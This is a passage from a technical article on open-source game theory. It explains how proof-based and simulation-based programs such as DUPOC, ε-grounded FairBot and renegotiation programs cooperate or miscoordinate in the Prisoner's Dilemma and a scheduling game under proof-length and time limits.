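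A simulating program has a default of its own, the grounding action. An author might choose Defect because it looks safer, since a program that copies its opponent and grounds on Defect never cooperates with DefectBot. Suppose such a program meets ordinary ε-grounded FairBot, and both take their grounding action with probability 0.01. Let $c$ be the probability that the program grounded on Cooperate cooperates, and $d$ the probability that the program grounded on Defect does. Then

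$$c = 0.01 + 0.99\,d, \qquad d = 0.99\,c$$

The solution is $c \approx 0.503$ and $d \approx 0.497$. The chain of simulations ends in either program about equally often, and every simulation above that point copies that program's grounding action. The programs' expected payoffs are about 1.99 and 2.01, compared with 3 each if both had grounded on Cooperate.

If the programs use different values of ε, the one with the larger value usually ends the chain. When the program grounded on Defect has an ε of 0.1 and the other still has 0.01, both cooperate less than 10% of the time, and their expected payoffs are about 1.19 and 1.16. Against DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot, the program grounded on Defect does no better than DefectBot. Because it sometimes defects regardless of what its opponent does, those three programs can't prove what they need to, and they all defect.

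## Time limits, proof lengths and unreadable code

Most of the results so far are for programs that can search for proofs of any length, or simulate their opponent for as long as they need. But a program in an actual game must return an action at some point, and it usually defects if its proof search stops too early or its simulation runs out of time.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

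DUPOC with limit $k$ cooperates only if PA has a proof of at most $k$ characters that the opponent cooperates with it. If $k$ is 10, it defects even against CooperateBot, because no such proof fits into ten characters. It is easy to choose a high enough limit for opponents this simple. Critch and colleagues estimate that in any reasonable proof language, a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, is enough to prove what DefectBot does.

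Against a copy, the ordinary version of Löb's theorem isn't enough. It shows that a proof of cooperation exists, but that proof might be longer than $k$. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* therefore proves a version that keeps track of length. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, and let $\Box_n P$ again mean that $P$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The theorem is

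$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \rightarrow p(k)\big), \text{ then for some } \hat{k},\; \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\, p(k)$$

The limit $f(k)$ must grow faster than any constant multiple of $\log k$, assuming that checking a proof takes time proportional to its length. For two DUPOCs, $p(k)$ is the statement "DUPOC with limit $k$ cooperates with its copy" and $f(k) = k$, which grows much faster than required.

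The proof follows the unlimited one, with a budget for each step. The budget of $\sqrt{k}$ below is one choice that works:

1. Let $\Psi(k)$ be a sentence that says "if $\Psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $\sqrt{k}$ characters, then $p(k)$".
2. Suppose it has such a proof. PA can then prove that this proof exists, at a cost of some fixed multiple of $\sqrt{k}$ characters, and combine the two into a proof of $p(k)$. For large $k$ the total is below $k$, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. This establishes $\Psi(k)$ for every large $k$.
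3. Step 2 is a single argument about all large $k$ at once, so its length doesn't depend on $k$. Turning it into a proof about one particular $k$ mostly means writing that number down, which takes about $\log k$ characters.
4. For large $k$ this is less than $\sqrt{k}$. So $\Psi(k)$ does have a proof of the required length, and $p(k)$ follows.

If $k$ is a billion, $\sqrt{k}$ is about 31,600, but $k$ has only ten digits when written in decimal. Standard PA writes 5 as SSSSS0, so writing a billion this way would take more than a billion characters. Critch instead assumes a system that uses binary numbers and allows abbreviations.

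"For large $k$" means for $k$ above some threshold, which the theorem doesn't specify and which depends on the proof system and the two programs. Below it, two copies of DUPOC may both defect. Critch and colleagues list working out the proof lengths in general as an open problem. With a solution, the algorithm that computes the outcomes of matches between modal agents could also return the limit each program needs.

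### Different limits

Critch's theorem about G-fair programs allows the two limits to differ as long as both are above some threshold. It also gives each program an extra allowance for the length of its opponent's text. Suppose one program has a limit of 1,000 characters and the other's limit is a number with 2,000 digits. If the second program's text writes that number out, the first program can't state that the second cooperates, let alone prove it, within its own limit. The allowance solves this problem because writing out the number makes the second program's text longer, which increases the first program's allowance. With limits of a million and a billion, the allowance would hardly matter, because a billion takes few digits to write.

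An author therefore doesn't need to guess the other author's limit. Each only needs to choose a limit comfortably above a threshold that nobody has calculated. But a higher limit makes failed searches take longer, because they run until they reach it.

### Which designs have bounded versions

Critch and colleagues apply the bounded theorem to CIMCIC, CUPOD, DIMCID and the probabilistic DUPOC, and to DUPOC against CIMCIC. For CIMCIC, they reserve half of the limit for a proof of mutual cooperation and the other half for the extra lines that CIMCIC's implication needs.

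Oesterheld ignores the limit in his note on compatibility, but his argument for DUPOC and ε-grounded FairBot still works with one. If $E_k$ is the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC when DUPOC's limit is $k$, the same steps give $\Box_k E_k \rightarrow E_k$ for every $k$, and the bounded theorem then gives $E_k$ for all large enough $k$. CIMCIC only needs a limit large enough for a short proof based on ε-grounded FairBot's text.

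PrudentBot is the exception, as no bounded version of it seems to have been published. In 2016, Critch thought it "inevitable" that the other proof-based designs would have bounded versions. But Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper in 2021 that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved, and Critch and colleagues included the existence of a bounded PrudentBot in a list of open problems in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues have settled other problems from that list.

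The problem may be easier than this history suggests, and Critch and colleagues thought that current methods might be enough. In the following sketch, which isn't from a published paper, both of PrudentBot's searches have the limit $k$, and PrudentBot plays against a copy of itself.

1. PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, by the same argument as without a limit, and the proof grows only with the number of digits in $k$.
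2. For large $k$ this proof fits within the limit, and PA can verify that it does. PA therefore knows that each copy passes the other's DefectBot test.
3. The only remaining condition is a proof of at most $k$ characters that the copy cooperates. This is DUPOC's condition, so the bounded theorem applies.

A full proof would have to check the proof lengths in each step. The sketch also covers only two copies of PrudentBot with the same limit, not the other designs it might meet.

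### How long simulations take

Suppose player 1 submits ε-grounded FairBot with ε₁ and player 2 submits it with ε₂. Let $N_1$ be the expected number of program runs in a chain that begins with player 1's program, counting that program itself, and define $N_2$ in the same way for player 2. Player 1's program always runs once, and with probability $1-\varepsilon_1$ it starts a chain that begins with player 2's program:

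$$N_1 = 1 + (1-\varepsilon_1)N_2, \qquad N_2 = 1 + (1-\varepsilon_2)N_1$$

Solving these gives

$$N_1 = \frac{2-\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}$$

If both values are ε, this is 1/ε, so two programs with ε = 0.01 need 100 runs each on average. If ε₁ is 0.1 and ε₂ is 0.01, player 1's program needs only 17.4. The larger value mostly determines the running time, so both programs are fast if either value is large.

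These are averages, and some chains are much longer. Suppose the rules allow 100 runs for each submitted program, including all the simulations inside it, and count a time-out as defection. A chain is still going after 100 runs with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{100}$$

For ε = 0.01, this is 37%, even though the limit equals the average. The two players' chains are independent, so if each times out with probability $t$, each author expects $3 - 2t$. A larger ε makes time-outs rare but gives more away to DefectBot:

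| ε | Average runs without a limit | Chance of a time-out | Payoff against a copy | Payoff against DefectBot | What DefectBot's author gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 100 | 37% | 2.27 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| **0.02** | 50 | 13% | 2.73 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| **0.05** | 20 | 0.6% | 2.99 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| **0.1** | 10 | 0.003% | 3.00 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 loses 0.04 against DefectBot and gains 0.72 against a copy that makes the same change. Against an opponent that keeps ε = 0.01, the change still gains 0.64, because the chance of a time-out falls to about 5%. The change is therefore worthwhile unless the author expects to meet DefectBot about 16 times as often as this opponent. Under a time limit, very small values of ε are a poor choice, even though they look safest.

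With the limit, two copies of ε-grounded FairBot are also no longer an exact equilibrium. CooperateBot never causes a time-out here, so its author gets 3 against ε-grounded FairBot, which is more than the 2.27 that a copy gets at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.05 the gain from switching to CooperateBot is only about 0.01.

In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan called the repeated simulations "a little bit wasteful", since the time that two DUPOCs need doesn't depend on anything like ε. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could avoid most of the work. If it recognises that both programs are ε-grounded FairBots, it can draw the length of the chain at random instead of running it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it doesn't need the length, because every chain ends in cooperation. Relying on recognition is much safer here than in Cooperate with Copies, because if the compiler fails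 to recognise an opponent due to an extra space, the program runs the simulations as usual and only loses time.

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that any program that has to reach a conclusion about its opponent within a limit may fail to do so, whether it uses simulation or another method. The post describes a program with a limited budget that times out against ε-grounded FairBot.

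### Running a proof search

When ε-grounded FairBot meets DUPOC, it usually has to run DUPOC's entire proof search. Critch and colleagues define the simplest possible search, which goes through all strings of characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a proof. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are $10^{100}$ strings of length 50, and any interesting proof is longer than that.

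Under any realistic time limit, this version of DUPOC times out. ε-grounded FairBot then times out too, except when it cooperates without running DUPOC. If time-outs count as defection, the expected payoff is $1 + 3\varepsilon$ for DUPOC's author and $1 - \varepsilon$ for the other author. According to the theorem, which assumes no time limits, each would get 3.

Oesterheld argued in his 2018 paper that simulation takes less computation than proof search, and Critch and colleagues concede that the exponential running time of proof search could be prohibitive. They reply that the programmer can choose the order of the search. The bounded theorem requires only that a short enough proof exists and that the program would find it, so the search can begin with the most likely candidate. If both DUPOCs first try the proof of their own mutual cooperation, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch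 and colleagues think that verification can even be faster than simulation, because one well-chosen proof replaces the whole chain of simulations.

This works well for opponents that the author has anticipated. A proof about a copy of DUPOC does not cover an opponent with a different text, so the program needs a separate, adaptable template for each design. Authors who write separately would have to hope that each program has a template for the other's design. For other opponents, the program needs a general proof search that works well, such as one using the heuristics in existing proof assistants. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the implementations may vary. They conjecture that two DUPOCs with heuristic search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave open how different the two could be.

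If the search is fast enough, ε-grounded FairBot needs only slightly more time than DUPOC, because it runs the search at most once. But if DUPOC finishes just before the deadline, even that extra time could make ε-grounded FairBot miss it.

### Code that is hard to prove things about

A fast search doesn't help if there is no short proof about the opponent's code to find. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, where it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output. In the interview, Oesterheld raised the same doubt about the proof-based approach, asking which programs one can prove things about in practice.

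If a program halts, one can in principle prove what it does by writing out every step of the computation. For a network that performs billions of operations, that proof has billions of steps. DUPOC could try this proof first, but to write it down it would have to run the network, as a simulating program does.

Suppose such a network reads DUPOC's text and cooperates. DUPOC finds no proof within its limit, so it defects and its author gets 4, while the network's author gets 0. ε-grounded FairBot only has to run the same network once to find that it cooperates, so both authors get 3. This is one reason Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof search.

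Critch and colleagues regard DUPOC's strictness as a virtue. It rewards only cooperation that it can verify, so programmers who write "spaghetti code" have a reason to write something clearer. DUPOC couldn't be much more lenient without giving up its protection against defectors, because it can't tell a program whose cooperation it hasn't proved from one that is about to defect. But the incentive only works on programmers who know that their program may meet a DUPOC and who can make their code readable. Someone who has already trained a network and can't explain it has no way to respond to the incentive.

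Not all of the code has to be readable, however. Consider a program that puts a simple rule in front of a network:

```
Readable Rule First (opponent's text, own text):
    if there is a short enough proof that the opponent
       cooperates with this program:
        return Cooperate
    return network(opponent's text)
```

The first few lines are enough to show that the program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent does, whatever the network would have done. With a suitable length limit, the program is therefore G-fair, so by Critch's theorem it cooperates with DUPOC if both limits are high enough. As with Howard's comparison of subroutines, only a small part of the program matters, but here that part doesn't have to be written identically in both programs.

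## Games with more than one way to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two authors who want cooperation want the same outcome. Many other games have several good outcomes, and the authors may disagree about which is best. Oesterheld said in the interview with Filan that in games with different kinds of cooperation, a program that cooperates "in slightly the wrong way" should still lead to a good outcome. This is hard to achieve because two programs can both be written to cooperate and still get nothing.

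DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use a small example that they call the Scheduling Game. Two people leave it to their AI assistants to choose a time for a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot:

| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
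| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 prefers Slot 1, player 2 prefers Slot 2, and both would rather meet in Slot 3 than not at all. Meeting in Slot 1 or Slot 2 is Pareto-efficient, meaning no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Meeting in Slot 3 is not efficient, since moving to Slot 1 would give player 1 two more points without lowering player 2's score.

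Cooperation in the Scheduling Game is stable even if the programs can't read each other's code, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both programs always choose Slot 1, neither player can gain by switching, because a different slot yields 0. The same is true of Slot 2 and Slot 3. But if player 1 submits a program from the Slot 1 equilibrium and player 2 submits one from the Slot 2 equilibrium, both get 0, an outcome game theorists call miscoordination.

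### Copying programs with different grounding actions

ε-grounded FairBot has a natural counterpart in this game:

```
Copy the Slot (opponent's text, own text):
    with probability ε:
        return the author's favourite slot
    return opponent(own text)
```

The results below come from applying the definition to a case where player 1's program grounds in Slot 1 and player 2's in Slot 2. If both authors had the same favourite slot, every chain of simulations would end in that slot and the two players would always meet.

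Suppose each program uses its own random numbers. Let $s_1$ be the probability that player 1's program chooses Slot 1, and $s_2$ the probability that player 2's program does. Then

$$s_1 = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,s_2, \qquad s_2 = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_1$$

For ε = 0.1, the solution is $s_1 \approx 0.526$ and $s_2 \approx 0.474$. The two programs run separate chains of simulations, so their choices are independent. Both choose Slot 1 with probability 0.526 · 0.474 ≈ 0.249, and both choose Slot 2 with the same probability. They therefore meet 49.9% of the time, and each author expects

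$$3 \cdot 0.249 + 1 \cdot 0.249 \approx 1.0$$

This is no better than meeting in Slot 3 every time. A smaller ε hardly helps, because the chance of a meeting never rises above 50%.

It might seem that the programs would do better if both chains stopped at the same point. Suppose the game gives both programs the same list of random numbers. Each program looks at the first number, takes its grounding action if that number is below ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent with the rest of the list. If both use the same ε, the two chains now have the same length. But they begin with different programs, so they also end with different programs:

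| Simulations in each chain | Player 1's program chooses | Player 2's program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
| **1** | Slot 2 | Slot 1 |
| **2** | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
| **3** | Slot 2 | Slot 1 |

The pattern continues like this for longer chains. The programs never meet, and both authors get 0.

With different values of ε, they sometimes do meet. A random number that lies between the two values stops only the program with the larger ε. One chain then ends in that author's favourite slot, while the other continues and may end there too. These are the expected payoffs, with player 1's first:

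| Player 1's ε | Player 2's ε | Private random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0 |
| **0.2** | 0.1 | 1.48, 0.77 | 1.07, 0.36 |
| **0.5** | 0.1 | 2.25, 0.79 | 2.18, 0.73 |
| **1** | 0.1 | 2.70, 0.90 | 2.70, 0.90 |
| **1** | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ε mostly affected the running time. Here, each author wants a larger ε than the other's, so they disagree about ε just as they disagreed about the slots. At ε = 1, a program ignores its opponent and always chooses its author's favourite slot. This is the best choice if the other program copies it, and the worst if the other program also always chooses its own author's favourite.

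Proof-based programs can avoid this if their authors choose the right default. Suppose player 1's program searches PA for a proof that the opponent chooses Slot 1, and chooses Slot 1 if it finds one. If not, it does the same for Slot 2, and if that fails too, it chooses Slot 3. Player 2's program is identical except that it tries Slot 2 before Slot 1. If both programs tried the same slot first, both would choose it, by Löb's theorem. With opposite orders, each program would choose the other author's favourite only after a failed search, and PA can't prove that a search in PA fails. So neither program finds a proof, both choose Slot 3, and each author gets 1. If each program defaulted to its own author's favourite slot instead, both authors would get 0.

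### Programs that share random numbers

Shared random numbers are also the basis of the programs that Cooper and colleagues designed for three or more players. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and then does the following:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count is its time step.
2. If the count is 0, it takes the action it would take in the first round of a repeated game.
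3. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, at each earlier time step. To put a program on an earlier time step, it removes numbers from the front of the list before passing the list on.
4. It chooses an action based on the resulting history.

All the simulations stop at the same number in the list, so they no longer multiply forever. But many are duplicates, and Cooper and colleagues show that the expected running time is infinite for small ε unless the programs store and reuse earlier results.

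Because these programs look at the whole simulated history, they can identify who defected first and punish that player. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem that resembles Tennenholtz's but also covers payoffs that the players can reach only with a shared random device. In the Scheduling Game, for example, the players could use a shared coin toss to choose between Slot 1 and Slot 2, for an expected payoff of 2 each. If they randomise independently, the highest equal payoff they can expect is 1 each.

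To get these payoffs, the programmers have to agree on several conventions in advance. The next three examples follow from how the programs work, but they aren't from the paper.

Both programs must use the same rule for deciding at which time step to stop. Suppose one program stops at the first number below ε, and the other at the first number above 1 − ε. The two rules look equivalent, but no number in the list stops both programs. Whenever one program is about to stop, it has already started a simulation of the other that has to continue. A program therefore never returns an action unless it stops at the first number.

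They may also need the same ε. Suppose they agree to take turns, with Slot 1 on even time steps and Slot 2 on odd ones. With a common ε of 0.1, both programs are always on the same time step, so they always meet, and the expected payoffs are 2.05 and 1.95. If player 2 uses 0.2 instead, the programs are often on different time steps. Even if neither punishes the other for this, they meet only 74% of the time, and the expected payoffs fall to about 1.56 and 1.39.

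Finally, the programs have to interpret the numbers in the same way. If they toss a coin to choose a slot, and one program treats numbers below one half as Slot 1 while the other treats them as Slot 2, they never meet.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs with different values of ε still halt with probability 1, because a number below the smallest ε stops all of them. The programs also still cooperate with each other if they all cooperate in the first round and continue to cooperate until they see a defection. But the folk theorem assumes a common ε, so it no longer guarantees that nobody can gain by deviating.

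If the game doesn't provide a shared list, the programs' authors could try to create one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each author include a random string of bits in their program, and that the programs combine these strings to generate the list. If at least one author picks bits uniformly at random, the combined string is uniform and the others can't bias it. The authors still have to agree on where to put the strings and how to combine them. A finite string also allows only a limited number of time steps. At the last step, a program could detect that it isn't in a simulation and defect safely, although Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical.

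Without shared random numbers, the players can fail to cooperate at all. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. At most two can successfully defect, which gets them 14 each and leaves anyone who cooperates with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two do, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

The programs can sustain full cooperation if they share random numbers. If the random numbers are private, a pirate can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4 and bases this decision on a random number that stays the same throughout its opponents' simulations. Each of the other two programs' simulations then shows a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of what the other's simulations show and of whether the pirate really defects. The two programs therefore often fail to hire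 their lawyers together, or hire them when there is no defection to punish. The defecting pirate expects at least 10.65 gold pieces, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that no other simulationist programs satisfying a mild condition about halting can sustain it either.

Shared random numbers don't matter if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here meets this condition. Expected payoffs then depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on whether they cooperate at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games with private random numbers, although the theorem still uses a common ε. It doesn't apply to the Scheduling Game, where the payoffs depend entirely on whether both players choose the same slot at the same time.

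### Two authors who both insist

So far the authors have failed to meet because their programs didn't fit together. Authors who know exactly how the programs work can still miscoordinate if they have the wrong beliefs about each other. To describe this, DiGiovanni and colleagues use a concept called subjective equilibrium, which goes back to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Player 1 has a belief $\beta_1$, which assigns a probability to each program that player 2 might submit, and player 2 has a belief $\beta_2$ about player 1. Two programs and two beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each program maximises its author's expected payoff under that author's own belief:

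$$p_i \text{ maximises } \; \mathbb{E}_{p_j \sim \beta_i}\big[\,u_i(p_i(p_j),\, p_j(p_i))\,\big]$$

Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, each program only has to be a best response to what its author expects the other programs to do, and the author may be wrong.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which both authors are wrong. Player 1 thinks that player 2 is likely to submit this program:

```
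Demand Slot 2 (opponent's text):
    if opponent's text = "always Slot 1":
        return Slot 1
    return Slot 2
```

This expectation is reasonable, because the program gets player 2 the favourite slot against anyone who gives way and avoids a missed meeting with an opponent who never does. If player 1 expects it, the best response is "always Slot 1", which gets 3. Player 2 expects the equivalent program from player 1, so submits "always Slot 2". Each program is optimal given the beliefs of the player who submitted it, but the programs choose different slots and both players get 0.

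The beliefs don't have to be extreme. Suppose player 1 assigns probability $p$ to Demand Slot 2 and $1-p$ to "always Slot 2". Submitting "always Slot 1" then yields $3p$ on average. Any other program yields at most 1, because Demand Slot 2 and "always Slot 2" both respond to it with Slot 2. Player 1 therefore submits "always Slot 1" whenever $p$ is above one third.

Two programs that can read each other's source code can still fail to cooperate if each insists on a different way of cooperating. Their programmers have already submitted them by the time they read each other, and neither program contains instructions for what to do if both insist.

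### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two countries that would go to war over some territory. The countries could instead instruct their representatives to accept a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the war without giving up any chance of getting the territory. A renegotiation program contains this kind of instruction. It is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced for players who delegate a game to representatives.

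In a program game, a safe Pareto improvement is a way of changing both players' programs that never leaves either player worse off, whatever the original programs were, and that makes at least one player better off in some cases. DiGiovanni and colleagues achieve this by wrapping each original program, which they call the default program, in the following code:

```
Renegotiation Program (opponent's program):
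1   if the opponent is also a renegotiation program:
2       outcome = what the two default programs do against each other
3       if both programs specify the same improvement on outcome:
4           return this program's part of the improvement
5       else:
6           return this program's part of outcome
7   else:
8       return default program(opponent's program)
```

Suppose the default programs are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", and both authors have specified that any missed meeting should become a meeting in Slot 3.

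- Line 1 checks that the opponent has the same structure, with a default program and a rule for improvements.
- Line 2 runs the two default programs against each other. The outcome is Slot 1 for player 1 and Slot 2 for player 2, which is worth 0 to both.
- Line 3 applies both rules to this outcome. Both turn it into a meeting in Slot 3, so they agree.
- Line 4 returns Slot 3. The other program does the same, and each author gets 1.
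- Line 6 applies if the two rules give different results. Both programs then do what their defaults did, so the authors lose nothing by having tried.
- Line 8 applies if the opponent isn't a renegotiation program. The default program then plays as if there were no wrapper.

If the default programs had met in Slot 1, the rules would not have changed that outcome. Player 1 can therefore keep demanding Slot 1, and the renegotiation matters only if player 2 insists as well.

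DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players don't expect to look weak for being willing to renegotiate. Each player is certain that if the two programs don't agree on an improvement, the opponent's program will treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default program alone. The player's own default program must treat the opponent's renegotiation program the same way.

Under this assumption, wrapping a program never lowers its author's expected payoff. The outcome is the same as without the wrapper unless the opponent agrees to the same improvement, in which case it is at least as good. This shows only that authors have no reason to avoid the wrapper. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that an author who expects the same payoff either way would choose to renegotiate, because it creates more opportunities to coordinate.

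The assumption is stronger than it looks, because the beliefs in the scheduling example violate it. Demand Slot 2 chooses Slot 1 only if the other program's text is exactly "always Slot 1". If player 1 wraps that program in a renegotiation program, the text changes, so Demand Slot 2 chooses Slot 2 and player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. If player 1 is confident of meeting Demand Slot 2, player 1 would therefore not use the wrapper. The example works only if Demand Slot 2 also chooses Slot 1 against a renegotiation program whose default is "always Slot 1", and player 2 would have to know about renegotiation programs to write it that way.

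### The Pareto meet minimum

The two authors may also specify different improvements. Suppose player 1's rule turns a missed meeting into Slot 3, while player 2's rule turns it into a shared coin toss between Slot 1 and Slot 2. Line 3 finds no agreement, so both get 0, although either rule would have helped both players. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

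DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program specify a set of acceptable improvements instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a selection function picks an efficient outcome from the overlap; otherwise, both programs stay with the default outcome. The programs can use shared random numbers to reach payoffs between those of the three slots.

How large each set should be depends on the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff that each player gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between the two. Player 1's lowest payoff among these is 1, in Slot 2, and player 2's is also 1, in Slot 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), which happens to be what they get in Slot 3.

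Suppose the programs would otherwise end at (0, 0). DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that player 1 add every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. These include player 1's favourite, (3, 1), as well as (2, 1) and (1, 1). Player 2 likewise adds every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 at least 1. The two additions share only (1, 1), so even the most stubborn players get at least 1 each.

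Neither author gives up any bargaining power by doing this. Player 1 never offers player 2 more than 1, which player 2 gets in every efficient outcome anyway, so the offer gives player 2 no reason to refuse (3, 1). If player 1 also offered (2, 2), say, player 2 might refuse (3, 1) to get it.

The sets have to depend on the opponent's program, because adding an outcome can leave the player who adds it worse off. Suppose that against some opponent, player 1's program would reach an agreement worth 1.5 to player 1 and 0.8 to player 2. If player 1 adds (1, 1) unconditionally, the selection function may choose it instead, and player 1 would then lose half a point. A conditional set avoids this by adding only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one they would otherwise have reached.

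DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that any programs that leave a player below the Pareto meet minimum have extended versions that give each player at least that minimum and that both authors like at least as much as the originals. The theorem requires each author to be certain that nobody punishes the use of these sets and that, if the author adds outcomes of the kind described above, the opponent's program will respond at most by adding some of the same outcomes. The selection function must also never make either player worse off when the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the function's previous choice.

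The economist Matthew Rabin introduced the Pareto meet minimum in 1991 to study players who talk before a game. In his model, players get at least this payoff if they know each other's strategies, but may get less if they can be wrong about them. The theorem about renegotiation extends the guarantee to authors who may be wrong about each other's programs, as long as they hold the two beliefs about punishment.

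DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in a longer preprint with the same title, prove that renegotiating repeatedly, with each round starting from the result of the last, doesn't guarantee the players anything more. For any number of rounds and any margin above the Pareto meet minimum, they construct a subjective equilibrium in which both players improve in every round but still end up within that margin.

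In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will eventually accept an outcome close to (3, 1), such as (2.99, 1.01). Player 1's best plan is then to offer player 2 slightly more in each round, but never more than 1.01 in total. If player 2 has the same belief about player 1, both make tiny concessions and end up with about 1.01 each. Their combined payoff is about 2.02, while every efficient outcome has a combined payoff of 4.

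### What the authors still have to agree on

Renegotiation makes it unnecessary for the authors to agree on a slot, but each program still checks, on line 1, whether the opponent's text fits a known template. If two people invent renegotiation separately and write it differently, both checks fail and both programs fall back on their defaults. Suppose half of all authors use one template and half use another, and that authors with opposite favourites meet at random, all with stubborn default programs. Each gets 1 when the templates match and 0 when they don't, for an average of 0.5. Two versions of Cooperate with Copies have the same problem, although a template leaves the authors free to choose different default programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave to future work the case where programs can't verify a template.

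The programmers also need to choose the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to disagree about which one, and compare the choice to agreeing on a programming language. Whatever outcome the programs reach with one function, they could also reach with another by changing their sets of acceptable outcomes, so neither function favours either player. The programmers still have to coordinate, though, and if they never communicate, they could easily choose different functions. This does no harm if the sets overlap in only one outcome, because every function then selects it. If the overlap is larger, the programs may choose parts of different outcomes and again fail to coordinate.

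The floor's usefulness depends on the game. In the Scheduling Game, it raises a payoff of 0 to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the efficient outcomes include those in which one player cooperates and the other defects, so the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for both players. Either player can already secure 1 by submitting DefectBot.

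## Choosing a program without knowing the other author's choice

An author who works alone has to choose a program without knowing what the other author will submit. Knowing the Nash equilibria doesn't settle the choice, because an author's program in an equilibrium is only guaranteed to be a best response if the other author follows the same equilibrium. Critch and colleagues point out that in ordinary games, a player may have no reason to expect the other to follow a proposed equilibrium, even if neither would gain by deviating from it alone. They argue that players who understand each other well enough to share that expectation could often show each other their programs instead, and do better. But the program game also has many equilibria, so authors choosing programs face the same difficulty, which game theorists call the equilibrium selection problem.

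### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and focal points

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria using only their payoffs. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Risk dominance favours the safer choice when a player is unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two options, this is the option that does better on average against an opponent equally likely to choose either.

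Thomas Schelling had earlier described focal points, which are equilibria that stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place or time, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon.

Suppose each author can submit only DefectBot or one particular version of Cooperate with Copies. If both submit Cooperate with Copies, each gets a payoff of 3. Otherwise, each gets 1. Against an opponent who chooses between the two programs by tossing a coin, an author's expected payoff is 2 with Cooperate with Copies and 1 with DefectBot. Cooperate with Copies is therefore the better choice by both payoff criteria.

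When the authors can choose between two versions of Cooperate with Copies, they have a matching problem. They get 3 each if they choose the same version and 1 each if they don't, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either version. Only a focal point could help them match. They might both think of the shortest version, or of the one that Howard printed in 1988. But the people in Schelling's example only had to think of the same station, whereas these authors have to submit exactly the same text, including the spaces.

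The four robust designs avoid the matching problem. If ε is at most 2/3, θ is at most 1 − ε and the proof-based programs all search PA, any of the four earns 3 against any other. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. An author who expects the other to choose one of the four doesn't have to guess which one.

A focal point can even do harm here, because the best-known version of PrudentBot, the original with a threshold of 1, defects against every ε-grounded FairBot.

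### The author's sums

The two DefectBots are still an equilibrium, so an author also has to consider what happens if the other author defects. Suppose a share $s$ of opponents are ε-grounded FairBots and the rest are DefectBots. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{ε-grounded FairBot: } 3s + (1-\varepsilon)(1-s), \qquad \text{DefectBot: } (1+3\varepsilon)s + (1-s)$$

ε-grounded FairBot does better if

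$$s > \frac{\varepsilon}{2-2\varepsilon}$$

| ε | Share of ε-grounded FairBots above which it beats DefectBot |
|---|---|
| **0.01** | 0.5% |
| **0.05** | 2.6% |
| **0.1** | 5.6% |
| **0.3** | 21.4% |
| **0.5** | 50% |
| **2/3** | 100% |

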